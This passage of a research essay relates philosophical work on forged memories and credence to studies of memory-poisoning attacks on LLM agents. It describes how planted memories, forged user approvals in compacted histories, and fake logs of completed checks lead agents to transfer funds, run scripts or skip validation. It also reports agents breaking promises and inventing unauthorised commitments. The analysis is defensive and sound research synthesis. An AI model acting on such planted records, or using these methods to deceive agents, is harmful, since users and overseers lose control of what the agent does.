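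A borrower could try something similar by mixing the only note of a real debt with 99 convincing fakes. If only present evidence matters, each note is just 1% likely to be genuine, so the borrower has an excuse to turn away any lender who asks for repayment, despite knowing that one of the hundred debts is real. Under Schwarz's principle, mixing the notes gives the borrower no reason to doubt a debt they were sure of before.

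But Schwarz allows for doubt when tampering can change beliefs themselves. In his example, a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, somebody puts you into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty, and does so overnight. By Wednesday you remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure was.

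If genuine memories count as evidence and false ones don't, your credence that the treasure is in the blue chest should rise from one third to nearly 1 if it is there, and to one half if it isn't. Your credence rises either way, so you could predict on Sunday that you would come to favour the blue chest. Weatherson could probably avoid this result, since you know about the tampering and have a reason to distrust your memory. Schwarz prefers that you keep your credence at one third for each chest, because you know that your beliefs on Wednesday will be the same wherever the treasure is.

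If the guardians would have replaced Hugh's beliefs along with his memories, the same reasoning seems to apply to him, and Schwarz's answer would return to one half. A successful forger of agreements usually produces a false belief. So when a borrower knows that a forger may be at work, the three philosophers' conclusions are closer in practice than their theories suggest.

### Bets against a changed mind

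People who break conditionalization can predictably lose money. Suppose someone thinks a letter about an old loan has a 50% chance of arriving, and is 75% sure that the loan was real if the letter arrives. Once it has arrived, however, they will be only 65% sure. A bookmaker offers them two bets before the letter is due and a third if it comes (the numbers are from Hedden).

| | Letter, real loan | Letter, no loan | No letter |
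|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First bet | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Second bet | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Third bet | −35 | +65 | not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss, even though each bet looks fair when the bookmaker offers it. An extra cent is enough to make each bet attractive. David Lewis used a Dutch book argument to defend conditionalization.

Van Fraassen defended reflection in the same way. The table illustrates his argument if we replace the letter's arrival with the bettor being 65% sure tomorrow that the loan was real. A bettor who is 75% sure today that the loan was real, supposing that they will be 65% sure tomorrow, again loses 5 whatever happens.

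But there are good reasons to break reflection. Suppose you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. You shouldn't be 99% sure of it now. As Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, some philosophers conclude that arguments from bets made at different times must be flawed.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) defends the argument for conditionalization and rejects the argument for reflection. To test them, Briggs keeps the bets and the evidence the same and considers how the bets would have turned out if the bettor had held different opinions. When the letter arrives, the three bets lose 5 whatever anybody thinks about the loan. Briggs calls this incoherence, a real fault in how the bettor's opinions fit together.

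In van Fraassen's version, the bettor is betting partly on their own future opinion. If they turn out not to be 65% sure tomorrow, they will have made only the first two bets, and they lose 5. If they had been 65% sure and the loan had been real, those two bets would have won them 30. The loss is certain only because of what the bettor happens to believe. Briggs calls this self-doubt, meaning that you suspect yourself of incoherence, and it is often sensible.

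Briggs's replacement for reflection explains why Hugh, on the road, is right to doubt his future judgement. Under this rule, you take the credence you expect to have and subtract the amount by which you expect it to be too high. Hugh expects a credence of 0.5 when everything he has learned supports 1, so the amount is −0.5, and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. He should therefore stay certain while he can see the mountains. Likewise, a lender who expects to doubt a loan next year need not doubt it today for that reason, and should get it witnessed while still sure.

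The drop in confidence at the gate is different because it breaks conditionalization. Schwarz describes two trades that would exploit it. On the road, Hugh pays 90 for a ticket worth 100 if he came by the mountains. In the city he is only half sure that he did, so he sells the ticket back for 60, losing 30. A lender who comes to doubt a genuine loan could lose money in the same way, by selling the claim for a fraction of its value. Briggs would count the drop as incoherence, but allows that incoherence is sometimes unavoidable or even advisable.

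Hedden is not persuaded by any of this. He compares the bettor's earlier and later selves to two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people with different opinions can together lose money to a bookmaker without either being irrational, and he thinks the same is true of one person at two times. He also cites Anna Mahtani's published rebuttal of Briggs's distinction. Schwarz replies that nothing forces a person in his own examples to change their mind, so they could avoid the loss by keeping their earlier belief.

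### One rule for genuine and forged memories

Even if genuine memories deserve more trust than forged ones, people can't act on the difference when they can't detect it. Schwarz compares a red wall with a white wall under red light. Some philosophers hold that only somebody looking at the red wall should believe it is red, but nobody could build an observer that followed this rule if the two walls looked exactly alike to it. Similarly, "pay genuine debts and refuse forged ones" is good advice, but neither Sati nor Joe can follow it. A person deciding in advance what to do about remembered debts has to choose one policy for both genuine and forged ones.

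Someone who is certain they owe a debt may still have reason not to pay it at once. In his discussion of the sea traveller, Schwarz suggests that someone certain of having crossed the mountains might still refuse to bet much on it, because they know they would make the same bet if they had come by sea and falsely believed they had crossed the mountains. A borrower could likewise ask for proof before repaying a loan they feel sure about. An honest lender would have to wait, but would still get the money.

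The best proof comes from someone whose memory the forger can't change. Weatherson imagines that Hugh hides a camera in his glasses and that Laurie watches the journey on a distant screen. The guardians have no power over Laurie's memory, so once Hugh is in the city and unsure how he got there, he could ask her.

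## Experiments on planting false entries in an agent's memory

The probability that a remembered agreement is genuine depends partly on how easily someone can plant a false one. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by attacking agents. The success rates they report can measure different things. A writing rate is the share of attempts that get false content into the store. A retrieval rate is the share of later tasks in which the harness gives that content back to the model. A use rate is the share of those tasks in which the agent then acts on it.

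### Attackers who are ordinary users

Earlier attacks on agent memory mostly assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can plant false entries just by asking the agent questions. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that keep one memory for all users and look up similar past requests before answering. In one experiment, the attacker asked a medical-records agent questions containing the false claim that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's ID. The agent followed this claim in its reasoning, which the harness saved as an example for future requests. When a different user asked about the first patient, the agent looked up the second, a mistake that could lead to a wrong prescription.

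Besides the medical agent, the researchers attacked a shopping agent and a quiz-answering agent, with the agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Each of six set-ups had nine pairs of names, such as two patients or two products. For each pair, the attacker sent 10 or 15 hostile queries, and the researchers then asked 10 or 30 test questions. On average, 98.2% of the hostile queries produced the intended false reasoning, and the agent reproduced it in 76.8% of the test questions. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of patient records to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. It doesn't show whether an agent that resisted the attack had retrieved the false record and ignored it or had never retrieved it.

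Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked agents that handle money. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, and agents built with it manage more than $25 million. ElizaOS keeps the conversations of all users and platforms in one database. On the chat platform Discord, the attacker sent an ElizaOS agent a made-up past conversation, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the harness stored the whole message. When a different user, on X, asked the agent to transfer cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost anything. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

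A genuine record can also help an attacker. Instructions to distrust text from X stopped the agent from obeying a stranger who simply asked for money, but they failed when the agent's owner had recently made a real transfer through another channel. Patlan and colleagues think the similar transaction in the agent's history led the model to treat the stranger's request as normal.

The researchers built a benchmark with 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attack cases. They put false memories straight into the model's input, so the benchmark measures how often models act on false memories, not whether an attacker can plant them. The strongest of the four models still acted on them 55.1% of the time. Attacks with the same core text almost never worked on the strongest models when the text arrived in a tool result, which suggests that the models trusted the false memories more because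 they looked like the models' own.

### False memories from a document

An attacker who cannot talk to the agent can still write something the agent may read. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in news articles, legal filings, computer code and other documents that a user might give to an assistant. The text was meant to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as that the user likes a certain brand or wants files uploaded to a certain address. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory has no effect until the assistant recalls it in a later conversation.

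Researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false memory on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. In 500 of these, the false memory was meant to change how the assistant talks to the user, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself decided what to store, it stored 99.8% of the first kind, the highest rate in the study, and 91.5% of the second. When a separate program decided, the rates fell to 75% and 46.5%.

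The 99.8% figure also comes from an attack that the researchers had refined through repeated trials. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and use in 400 new sessions without the original document. They tested these stages separately from the first so that even models that seldom stored false memories would encounter enough of them. In agent tasks related to the false memory, the harness retrieved it 94–98% of the time, and the agents acted on it in 60–89% of the sessions where they saw it. In unrelated tasks, both rates were below 20%.

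Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best at keeping false memories out, storing only 6.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. But in related tasks it retrieved 94% of the stored ones and acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Multiplying these rates gives an overall attack success rate of about 4%. Across the six models, the researchers report overall rates of 3–66% in related agent tasks and at most 5% in unrelated ones. They also tried 25 attacks on the live Claude website, and 24 got the false memory stored. That high rate partly reflects their choice of attacks that had already succeeded.

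Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, found a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.6. Their attacker plants a false record by chatting with the agent, and a chosen phrase in a later question retrieves it. When separate software managed the memory, Opus followed the false record 88% of the time. In Hermes, an open-source agent in which the model also decides what to store, Opus stored the false record in 20% of attempts and followed it in 12%, again about 60% of the records stored. A model that rarely stores false records can therefore still follow most of those it does store. Being selective about what to store gives little protection to an agent that relies on notes written by other software.

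*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) introduces *MemGhost*, an attack meant to make personal agents store false memories without telling the user. If the agent mentioned saving something, the user might catch the false memory. The attack's main targets are OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code Agent SDK, with memory kept in files.

### The same model in two agents

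Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Hermes on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between the agents come from their design. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering the four routes into memory described earlier and six classes of attack. The attacker controls only outside material such as web pages, emails and files.

Hermes stored the false content in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. In a later session on a related subject, Hermes acted on 64.7% of the false records it had stored, and OpenClaw on 17.4%. These last two figures count changes in behaviour, so they cover both retrieval and use, although the benchmark labels them retrieval rates. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

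Much of the gap comes from how the two systems retrieve memory. Hermes puts its stored memory into the model's input at the start of every session, so the input always includes the false record. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests a search. Its lower rate doesn't mean that the model was more sceptical in OpenClaw, since the model may never have requested one.

Storage rates also varied by class of attack. Hermes was most likely to store claims repeated in its working history, keeping 85.2% of them, because repetition made them look important during compaction. OpenClaw stored only 8.3% of the false statements that looked like ordinary facts and came with no instruction to remember them, while Hermes stored 64.5%.

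The class closest to a forged record is a false precedent, a made-up account of a past task with its method and successful outcome. OpenClaw stored 31.7% of these and repeated the method in 11.7% of the stored cases. For Hermes, the figures were 73.3% and 35.5%. OpenClaw therefore both stored a false precedent and repeated its method in about 4% of all cases, and Hermes did so in about 26%.

These results may not carry over to other models. In the benchmark's email, chat and web-browsing cases, the agent also receives the hostile text in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches a web page on its own may not get this warning.

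### One false record over many sessions

Most of these experiments test the agent in one later session. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues instead ran sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. The 155 sequences cover office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more. In banking, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account, and in travel, to recommend a certain hotel.

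The researchers compared five memory systems, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. In sequences with only one type of work, four of the systems stored at least part of the false content more than 97% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, which keeps short facts extracted from each session, did so 61% of the time. The systems retrieved the content in 33–90% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 8–21% of them. When the researchers tuned the hostile text for each memory system, the agent carried out the aim in 9–46% of tasks.

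Retrieval did not reliably predict behaviour. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, a system called Graphiti retrieved the tuned content in 38% of later tasks, but the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 0.3%.

False content also spread to new records. When an agent retrieves a false record and acts on it, the harness may save an account of the session that repeats the false content. In about 40% of the tasks where A-MEM, a system that stores linked notes, returned false content, it returned at least one of these later entries, even without tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established practice. The effect could be worse with a forged bill, because once the agent pays it, its memory contains a true record of a payment to the forger, which makes the next bill more convincing.

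### Stores that already hold genuine records

An agent that has worked for months has many genuine records, which compete with the false one for retrieval. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) by repeating the MINJA attack on a medical-records agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the memory already held genuine records, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

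That result offers little reassurance because the store began with only six genuine records. The experiment also tested 50 versions of the attack on only one pair of patients, with one test question. Two of the genuine records were about the patient under attack, and the agent retrieved only three records at a time, so the genuine ones could easily crowd out the false ones. When the agent retrieved ten at a time, success rose again, to 38% and 27%. Sunil and colleagues expect that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack in this way, but they did not test a large store.

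MemoryDojo offers a better test. Yang and colleagues took 31 sequences that mix all four types of work and ran each with four attacker goals. They started once from an empty memory and once from a memory that had already processed about 48 genuine conversations. The first number in each table cell is for the empty memory, and the second is for the filled one.

| Memory system | Later tasks where false content came back (%) | Later tasks where the agent carried out the aim (%) | Runs where it did so at least once (%) |
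|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 70.0 → 38.0 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 46.8 → 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25.0 → 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 → 7.9 | 14.3 → 0 | 37.9 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 → 19.4 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32.3 → 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 → 44.2 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60.5 → 45.2 |

The genuine conversations had little effect on the storage of false entries but reduced their retrieval in every system. Afterwards, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. However, an attacker who wants one large payment needs to succeed only once, and the last column shows that attacks on Memora still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

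When Dong and colleagues raised the number of genuine queries in their MINJA tests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of patient records, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. They think the difference arises because questions about patients are short and similar, so records about other patients compete with the false ones.

Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 genuine records and tested two attacks on three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store. MINJA succeeded 1–26% of the time, and their own attack succeeded 77–95% of the time. Even with 7,000 genuine records, a single false one was retrieved more than 95% of the time. But their attack depends on the later question containing a phrase the attacker chose, so the attacker has to put the phrase there or get the user to do so.

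The size of the store therefore seems to matter less than whether it has a genuine record that fits the later request better than the false one. A forged agreement with a regular supplier would have to compete with genuine records of dealings with that supplier, but it would have hardly any competition if the agent had never dealt with the supplier.

### Why the rates differ so much

*MemPoison* by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), which has the same name as Wang and colleagues' paper, reports rates that look quite different from MemoryDojo's. It tested 1,227 cases on ten models, with the false content arriving through a user's message, a tool result or a message from another agent. Without defences, the models gave the answer the attacker wanted in 55–67% of cases. When the researchers ran each task without the false record, the models gave the right answer in 91–97% of runs, so ordinary mistakes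 explain little of the effect.

Part of the difference lies in what each rate is a share of.

| Study | Attacker's access | Written | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Questions to an agent with shared memory | 98.2% of hostile queries | Not separate | 76.8% of questions about the target |
| Patlan and colleagues, benchmark | False memory placed in the input | Not tested | Not tested | 55.1% of cases, strongest model |
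| Pulipaka and colleagues, agent actions | One document | 6.5–97% of attempts | 94–98% of related tasks | 60–89% of tasks with retrieval |
| Dash and colleagues | Outside material | 34.3% and 66.7% of attempts | Not separate | 17.4% and 64.7% of stored cases |
| Yang and colleagues, one type of work, untuned | One tool result | 61–99% of runs | 33–90% of later tasks | 8–21% of later tasks |
| Gao and colleagues | Messages or tool results | Not separate | Not separate | 55–67% of all cases |

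Suppose an agent carries out ten tasks after an attack, and only one of them involves paying a supplier. If it pays a forged bill in that task, MemoryDojo would count one success in ten. An experiment that only asked the agent to pay the supplier would count one in one, even though the agent behaved the same way and lost the same amount of money.

MINJA's attacker also gets more attempts, sending 10 or 15 hostile queries before the test begins, whereas MemoryDojo's gets one. MemoryDojo has a looser standard for success at the writing stage than Pulipaka and colleagues' study. It accepts a surviving fragment of the false content, while their study requires the stored memory to keep the attacker's meaning.

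Even for one model, the rate of storing false memories depends heavily on the harness, the program around the model, so a single figure means little without a description of the harness. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, and fewer when they used the styles of Claude and Gemini.

### Few of the planted records are agreements

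An agent can't learn from these experiments how likely a particular record is to be forged. In the earlier formula, that depends on $f$, the probability that somebody would implant a memory of an agreement that never happened. The writing rate is only one part of $f$, which also depends on how often attackers try and how often the agent reads what they have written. Researchers can't learn either of these from attacks they stage themselves.

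Some results should also be compared with runs in which the agent's memory contains no false entries, but the main figures don't include such runs. An agent is unlikely to send $10 to a stranger's account by chance, but it might recommend the attacker's hotel without any false entry. Any such recommendations would make the attack look more effective than it is.

A more basic limit is that most of the planted records are facts, preferences or instructions, not commitments. Gao and colleagues use all three, along with false reports about the state of a task. The memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' study are mostly about what the user likes or wants. An agent that acts on a false preference is trying to do what its user wants now, and the user can correct it. A forged agreement leads the agent to believe that somebody settled the matter earlier, perhaps with another party who isn't there to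 ask.

This could raise or lower the rates. An agent might follow a forged agreement more readily than a false preference, because the agreement gives it a reason not to ask again. It might also be more careful, because an agreement has terms and another party that it could check.

A false precedent is fairly close to an agreement, but it records only that the agent once did something, not that anybody agreed to it. One false memory in Patlan and colleagues' benchmark is closer, because it described a vote as already approved and needing no confirmation. Their overall rates combine it with memories that mention no approval, so the effect of the claimed approval is unknown. To measure it, an experiment would have to keep the requested action the same and vary only whether the record includes a claim that somebody had agreed to it.

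## Experiments on whether agents act on forged approvals and decisions

A forged agreement is useful to an attacker only if the agent keeps agreements. Most tests of promise-keeping put language models into simple games, where they readily break promises. Agents follow recorded instructions from their users much more faithfully, and forged approvals mainly exploit this tendency.

### Promises in games

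Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six classic games. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each diner gains 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But at a table of five, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more units of enjoyment and adds only 1.20 to their own share.

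The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models went against their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

However, the models had never made these announcements. The researchers assigned them so that every model would face the same situations, which made each promise in effect a forged record. The researchers also instructed the models to maximise their payout and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

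A model that ignored its supposed promise would still sometimes keep it by chance. It would break the promise about half the time in the three games with two options, and about five times in six in the three games with six options. That averages two-thirds if every announcement is equally common and each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini matched that rate, breaking 66.7% of its promises at every group size. The overall average is only ten points lower, so the promises seem to have had a small effect. Only Qwen3-30B kept most of its promises, breaking 29.4%.

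In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. When all five agents ran on the same model, how often they kept their promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game that pays everyone according to the lowest effort anyone makes, but broke 61.9% in a game where somebody has to bear a cost for the group. Across the games, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its promises, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%.

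Some broken promises did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, so they did better than the GPT agents, which all ordered the expensive dish.

The agents saw the results of each round and wrote trust scores for one another, which the harness gave back to them in the next round. Claude agents broke all their promises in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and 12–28% after that. This fits the argument that agents benefit from keeping their word when others remember, but the researchers did not run the games without these records for comparison. In the game that needs a volunteer, however, GPT-5.2 broke more promises as the rounds went on.

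When a group contained different models, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

These games are weak evidence of how an agent would treat a week-old agreement it finds in its memory. An agent gives up nothing by making an announcement, and nobody has delivered goods relying on one. Some real promises also fail simply because the agent can't do what it has promised, a problem that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines. An agent with no persistent memory, for example, can't keep a promise to remember something next week.

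### How outside text becomes the user's approval

A coding agent's history normally records who said what. Some harnesses flatten this history into plain text before summarising it, so only labels within the text identify each speaker. Text the agent read on a web page can then pass for a message from the user. Other harnesses keep each speaker's role in a separate field, which the page's text can't change.

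*Compaction Laundering*, an October 2026 study by Arshan Dabirsiaghi, compares five flattening harnesses with four that keep roles separate. In each history, Dabirsiaghi planted a false statement that the user had approved a command in advance. He then ran each harness's own summarising code and instructions on three models, producing 15 summaries per harness.

The five flattening harnesses recorded the approval as the user's own in 72 of 75 runs (87–100% per harness). The other four never did so in 60 runs. Their summaries often kept the planted text too, but attributed it to a document. Without the planted text, none of the nine harnesses produced a false approval.

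In a further test with the flattening harness pi, text falsely attributed to the user entered the summary as the user's instruction in 87% of runs. The same words were summarized as the user's instruction in only 6% of runs when they were presented as ordinary text from a document.

Dabirsiaghi tested whether agents act on forged instructions by giving the summaries to new agents that had not seen the original history and comparing their responses to forged and genuine instructions. One test used a restriction that told the agent to leave a certain folder alone, although its task required editing a file there. The other used an approval that let the agent run an installation script without asking.

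| Test | Genuine instruction | Forged instruction | No instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan avoids the restricted file | 98% of 48 runs | 92% of 48 runs | 6% of 48 runs |
| Agent runs the script, short history | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Agent runs the script, long history | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The forged restriction worked almost as well as the genuine one. One agent listed the files it would normally have edited and redesigned its solution to avoid them. An attacker could use such a restriction to keep a code-review agent away from a file containing a backdoor.

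The restriction test measures what agents planned, not what they did. It also pools results from three harnesses. Two of these keep roles separate in their real products, but the test used a flattened history for them, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how those products behave.

The approvals led agents to act. Forged and genuine approvals worked equally well, which is unsurprising because both summaries told the new agent the same thing and it had no other evidence. Agents ran the script less often when the history was long, but the drop was just as large for genuine approvals, so it doesn't suggest growing suspicion of the forgery. The approval was also less prominent in summaries of long histories. A model that rated its prominence from 1 to 5 gave it 5.0 for short histories and 3.0 for long ones.

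Five trials are too few to show that two rates are equal. If an agent runs the script in 2 of 5 trials, its true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 77%. But the experiment does show that agents don't reliably notice a forged approval.

### The live product

These agents read only a summary, whereas in normal use the same agent reads the suspicious page, forms an opinion of it, and later continues from a summary of its own work. *Compaction Laundering* therefore includes a test of the real pi program, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, with a scripted user who asks for help with failing software tests.

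The project's instructions pointed to a setup guide on an attacker-controlled website, and the guide recommended running a script. In the poisoned runs, the guide also contained one line written to look like the user's approval of the script. The clean runs used the same guide without that line, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of a claimed approval.

Before compaction, the agent in the poisoned runs inspected the script and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the script in 3 of 6 poisoned runs and 0 of 5 clean ones.

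In one recorded run, the agent had noticed that the script used an unencrypted connection, installed a program and registered the user's computer with an outside service. The summary kept all these concerns but added that the user had now approved running the script. When the user asked what came next, the agent ran the script within two seconds. In the matching clean run, the agent answered the same question by saying it needed approval first.

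The result is statistically weak. If the planted line had no effect and three of the eleven runs would have ended badly anyway, all three would have been poisoned runs about 12% of the time. There was also a sixth clean run, in which the agent ran the script at the start, before any compaction. Dabirsiaghi attributes this to the model's normal variation.

Whether the agent ran the script also depended on the user's next message. When the user only acknowledged its work, the agent didn't run the script in any of three poisoned runs, although two of the summaries contained the approval. When the user pressed for the tests to pass that evening, it ran the script in both poisoned and clean runs. The results of 3 of 6 and 0 of 5 come from a neutral message, which gave the clearest difference between the two groups, and are not an average over the things users might say.

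### When the agent's objections survive

In the live runs, the summary kept the agent's earlier refusal about half the time. To test how much protection such a refusal gives, Dabirsiaghi wrote histories in which the agent had already inspected the script, listed specific problems and declined to run it. He tried four kinds of forgery on two models. The agent ran the script in 1 of 40 forged runs and in none of 10 clean ones.

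In 27 of the 30 runs with a forged approval, the summary still presented it as the user's. However, the agent rarely acted on the approval when it appeared next to a list of unresolved security problems. Some summaries stated outright that the user's permission didn't make the script safe.

Some of these forgeries also included a claim that the agent had verified the script. This worked badly because the summarising model could compare the claim with the actual inspection in the same history. In one summary, the model described the verification as unsupported by the inspection. A claim that the user approved something is harder to refute because the history may contain nothing that contradicts it.

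The protection is probably weaker in practice, because the objections in this experiment were unusually thorough and the live agent lost its own objections in some of the runs that ended badly. But the result suggests that when an agent refuses something, it should record its reasons along with the refusal.

The agent's response also depended on how harmful the action was. In live testing, the agent never ran a command that would have stolen the user's credentials, even when the summary listed it as approved. In one case, the agent accepted that the user had approved the command but still refused to run it. A forged approval can therefore convince an agent that the user approved an action without making the agent take it. The scripts that agents did run were harmless test programs with a plausible purpose, so the success rates probably overstate the risk of an openly destructive action.

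The test agents also had no permission prompts or network restrictions, so the decision was left entirely to the model. Codex, one of the harnesses that keep roles separate, blocks network access by default, which would have stopped the script regardless of the model's decision.

### Forged records of completed checks

An attacker can also forge a record of the agent's own work rather than the user's approval. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) introduced one such attack, FARMA. The forged entries look like the agent's decision log and record a required check as already completed. Further entries cite the earlier ones, so that skipping the check looks like an established practice.

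The researchers assumed that the attacker could already write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin. They ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the forged log. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the first run and unsafely in the second.

In the main task, an agent had to validate patients' data before importing it into a medical database. With the forged log, it skipped validation in all 50 trials on each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The attack succeeded less often in two other tasks on GPT-4o-mini. A question-answering agent skipped its search for confirmation in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent bought a product without comparing it with others in 48%.

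Karamchandani and colleagues think the difference comes from what else the agent could see. The medical agent faced a simple choice and had only the log to rely on. The question-answering agent also had two relevant passages, and the shopping agent had three product listings. That is plausible, but the scoring could also explain part of the gap, because a trial counted as a failure for the attack if the agent skipped the check even with an empty memory.

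In the compaction study, a false claim that the agent had verified a script failed because the real inspection was still in the history. FARMA's medical agent had no such evidence, which would explain the different result. A forged record of a completed check therefore seems most dangerous when it is the only account of what happened.

Rahman and Kim compared genuine records with forged ones, using their own versions of the three tasks, including the purchase that the user had to confirm. When the log truthfully recorded that the agent had carried out the check, the agent could reasonably skip it the next time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so in every trial, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 99% of trials. When the log was a plainly worded forgery, all three models skipped the check in 180 of 180 trials.

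It is hard to train agents not to trust forged logs because they do the same thing when they reuse their own finished work, which saves time and money. Karamchandani and colleagues proposed SENTINEL, a filter that checks for suspicious wording, and Rahman and Kim reworded the forgeries to get past it.

### Policies that nobody adopted

A forged record can also report a decision by an organisation. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which three agents share a memory and together write reports from financial or medical information. They planted documents that looked like official compliance policies and called for reports to include customer or patient identifiers, which the real rules prohibited. The memory also held 90 genuine documents.

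In 59 of 65 cases with the open model gpt-oss-20b, the agent cited the planted policy as its authority in its written reasoning and then complied. In the other six, it complied without mentioning the policy.

The researchers kept these 65 documents, out of 70, partly because each had already changed what the agents did, so 59 of 65 is not a compliance rate. A better measure is how much more often the prohibited identifier appeared when the policy was in memory, which averaged 69 percentage points across the 65 documents. Counting the five excluded documents as having no effect would lower the average to about 64 points, which is still large.

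The citations show that agents can treat a forged decision as a reason and say so, but not that a supposed policy persuades agents better than a bare instruction. Ahad and colleagues wrote some bare instructions for comparison, but tested them only on the safety filters, not on the agents. Gpt-oss-20b helped write many of the planted policies, so they may have suited it unusually well. Four other small models showed somewhat smaller average increases, of 51 to 64 points.

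Someone investigating a bad report may conclude that the model is faulty and retrain it, while the forged policy stays in memory. Ahad and colleagues call this the "misattribution gap". They tested three diagnostic methods on 64 cases. One identified the model as the cause every time, another was right in half the cases, and the third could not distinguish between the explanations.

### False commitments without a forger

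Agents can also create records of agreements that nobody made. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories built from ordinary work, with no attacker, and looked for mistakes the agents didn't make when the memory was empty.

In one example, an agent summarised emails about two authorised severance payments, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Neither approval covered that employee, and the agent had invented the exact amount. If the agent saved this reply, its memory would hold an accurate record of a promise that nobody had authorised.

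In another case, based on real emails from the energy company Enron, an agent's memory correctly recorded a rule that only legal and credit staff could use a database. The agent retrieved the rule but misapplied it, promising access to a man whose status nobody had checked.

Mistakes caused by memory became more common as the memories grew, reaching rates of about 30–50% for some memory systems in the two simulated offices. The researchers had chosen requests that tended to cause trouble, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users would meet the problem. The automated judge was also too strict. A person who reviewed a sample agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases in which the judge had attributed a mistake to memory.

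Because of these mistakes, some agreements in the memory may be wrong even if no attacker can reach it. The £20,000 promise would pass as genuine if the only check were whether the agent itself wrote the record.

### Whether stronger models are at greater risk

Rahman and Kim claim that forged records are more dangerous for more capable models. Their main evidence comes from forgeries that only hint that a check has happened. The table also gives results for genuine logs, plainly worded forgeries, and forgeries that another model rewrote.

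| Model | Genuine log | Plain forgery | Forgery that hints | Automatic rewording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 98% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 100% | 44% | 62% |

The first three columns show how often the agent skipped the check after a genuine log, a plain forgery, and a hinting forgery. The last column shows the share of rewritten notes that worked. It covers only the medical task, so its figures can be compared with one another but not with the rest of the table.

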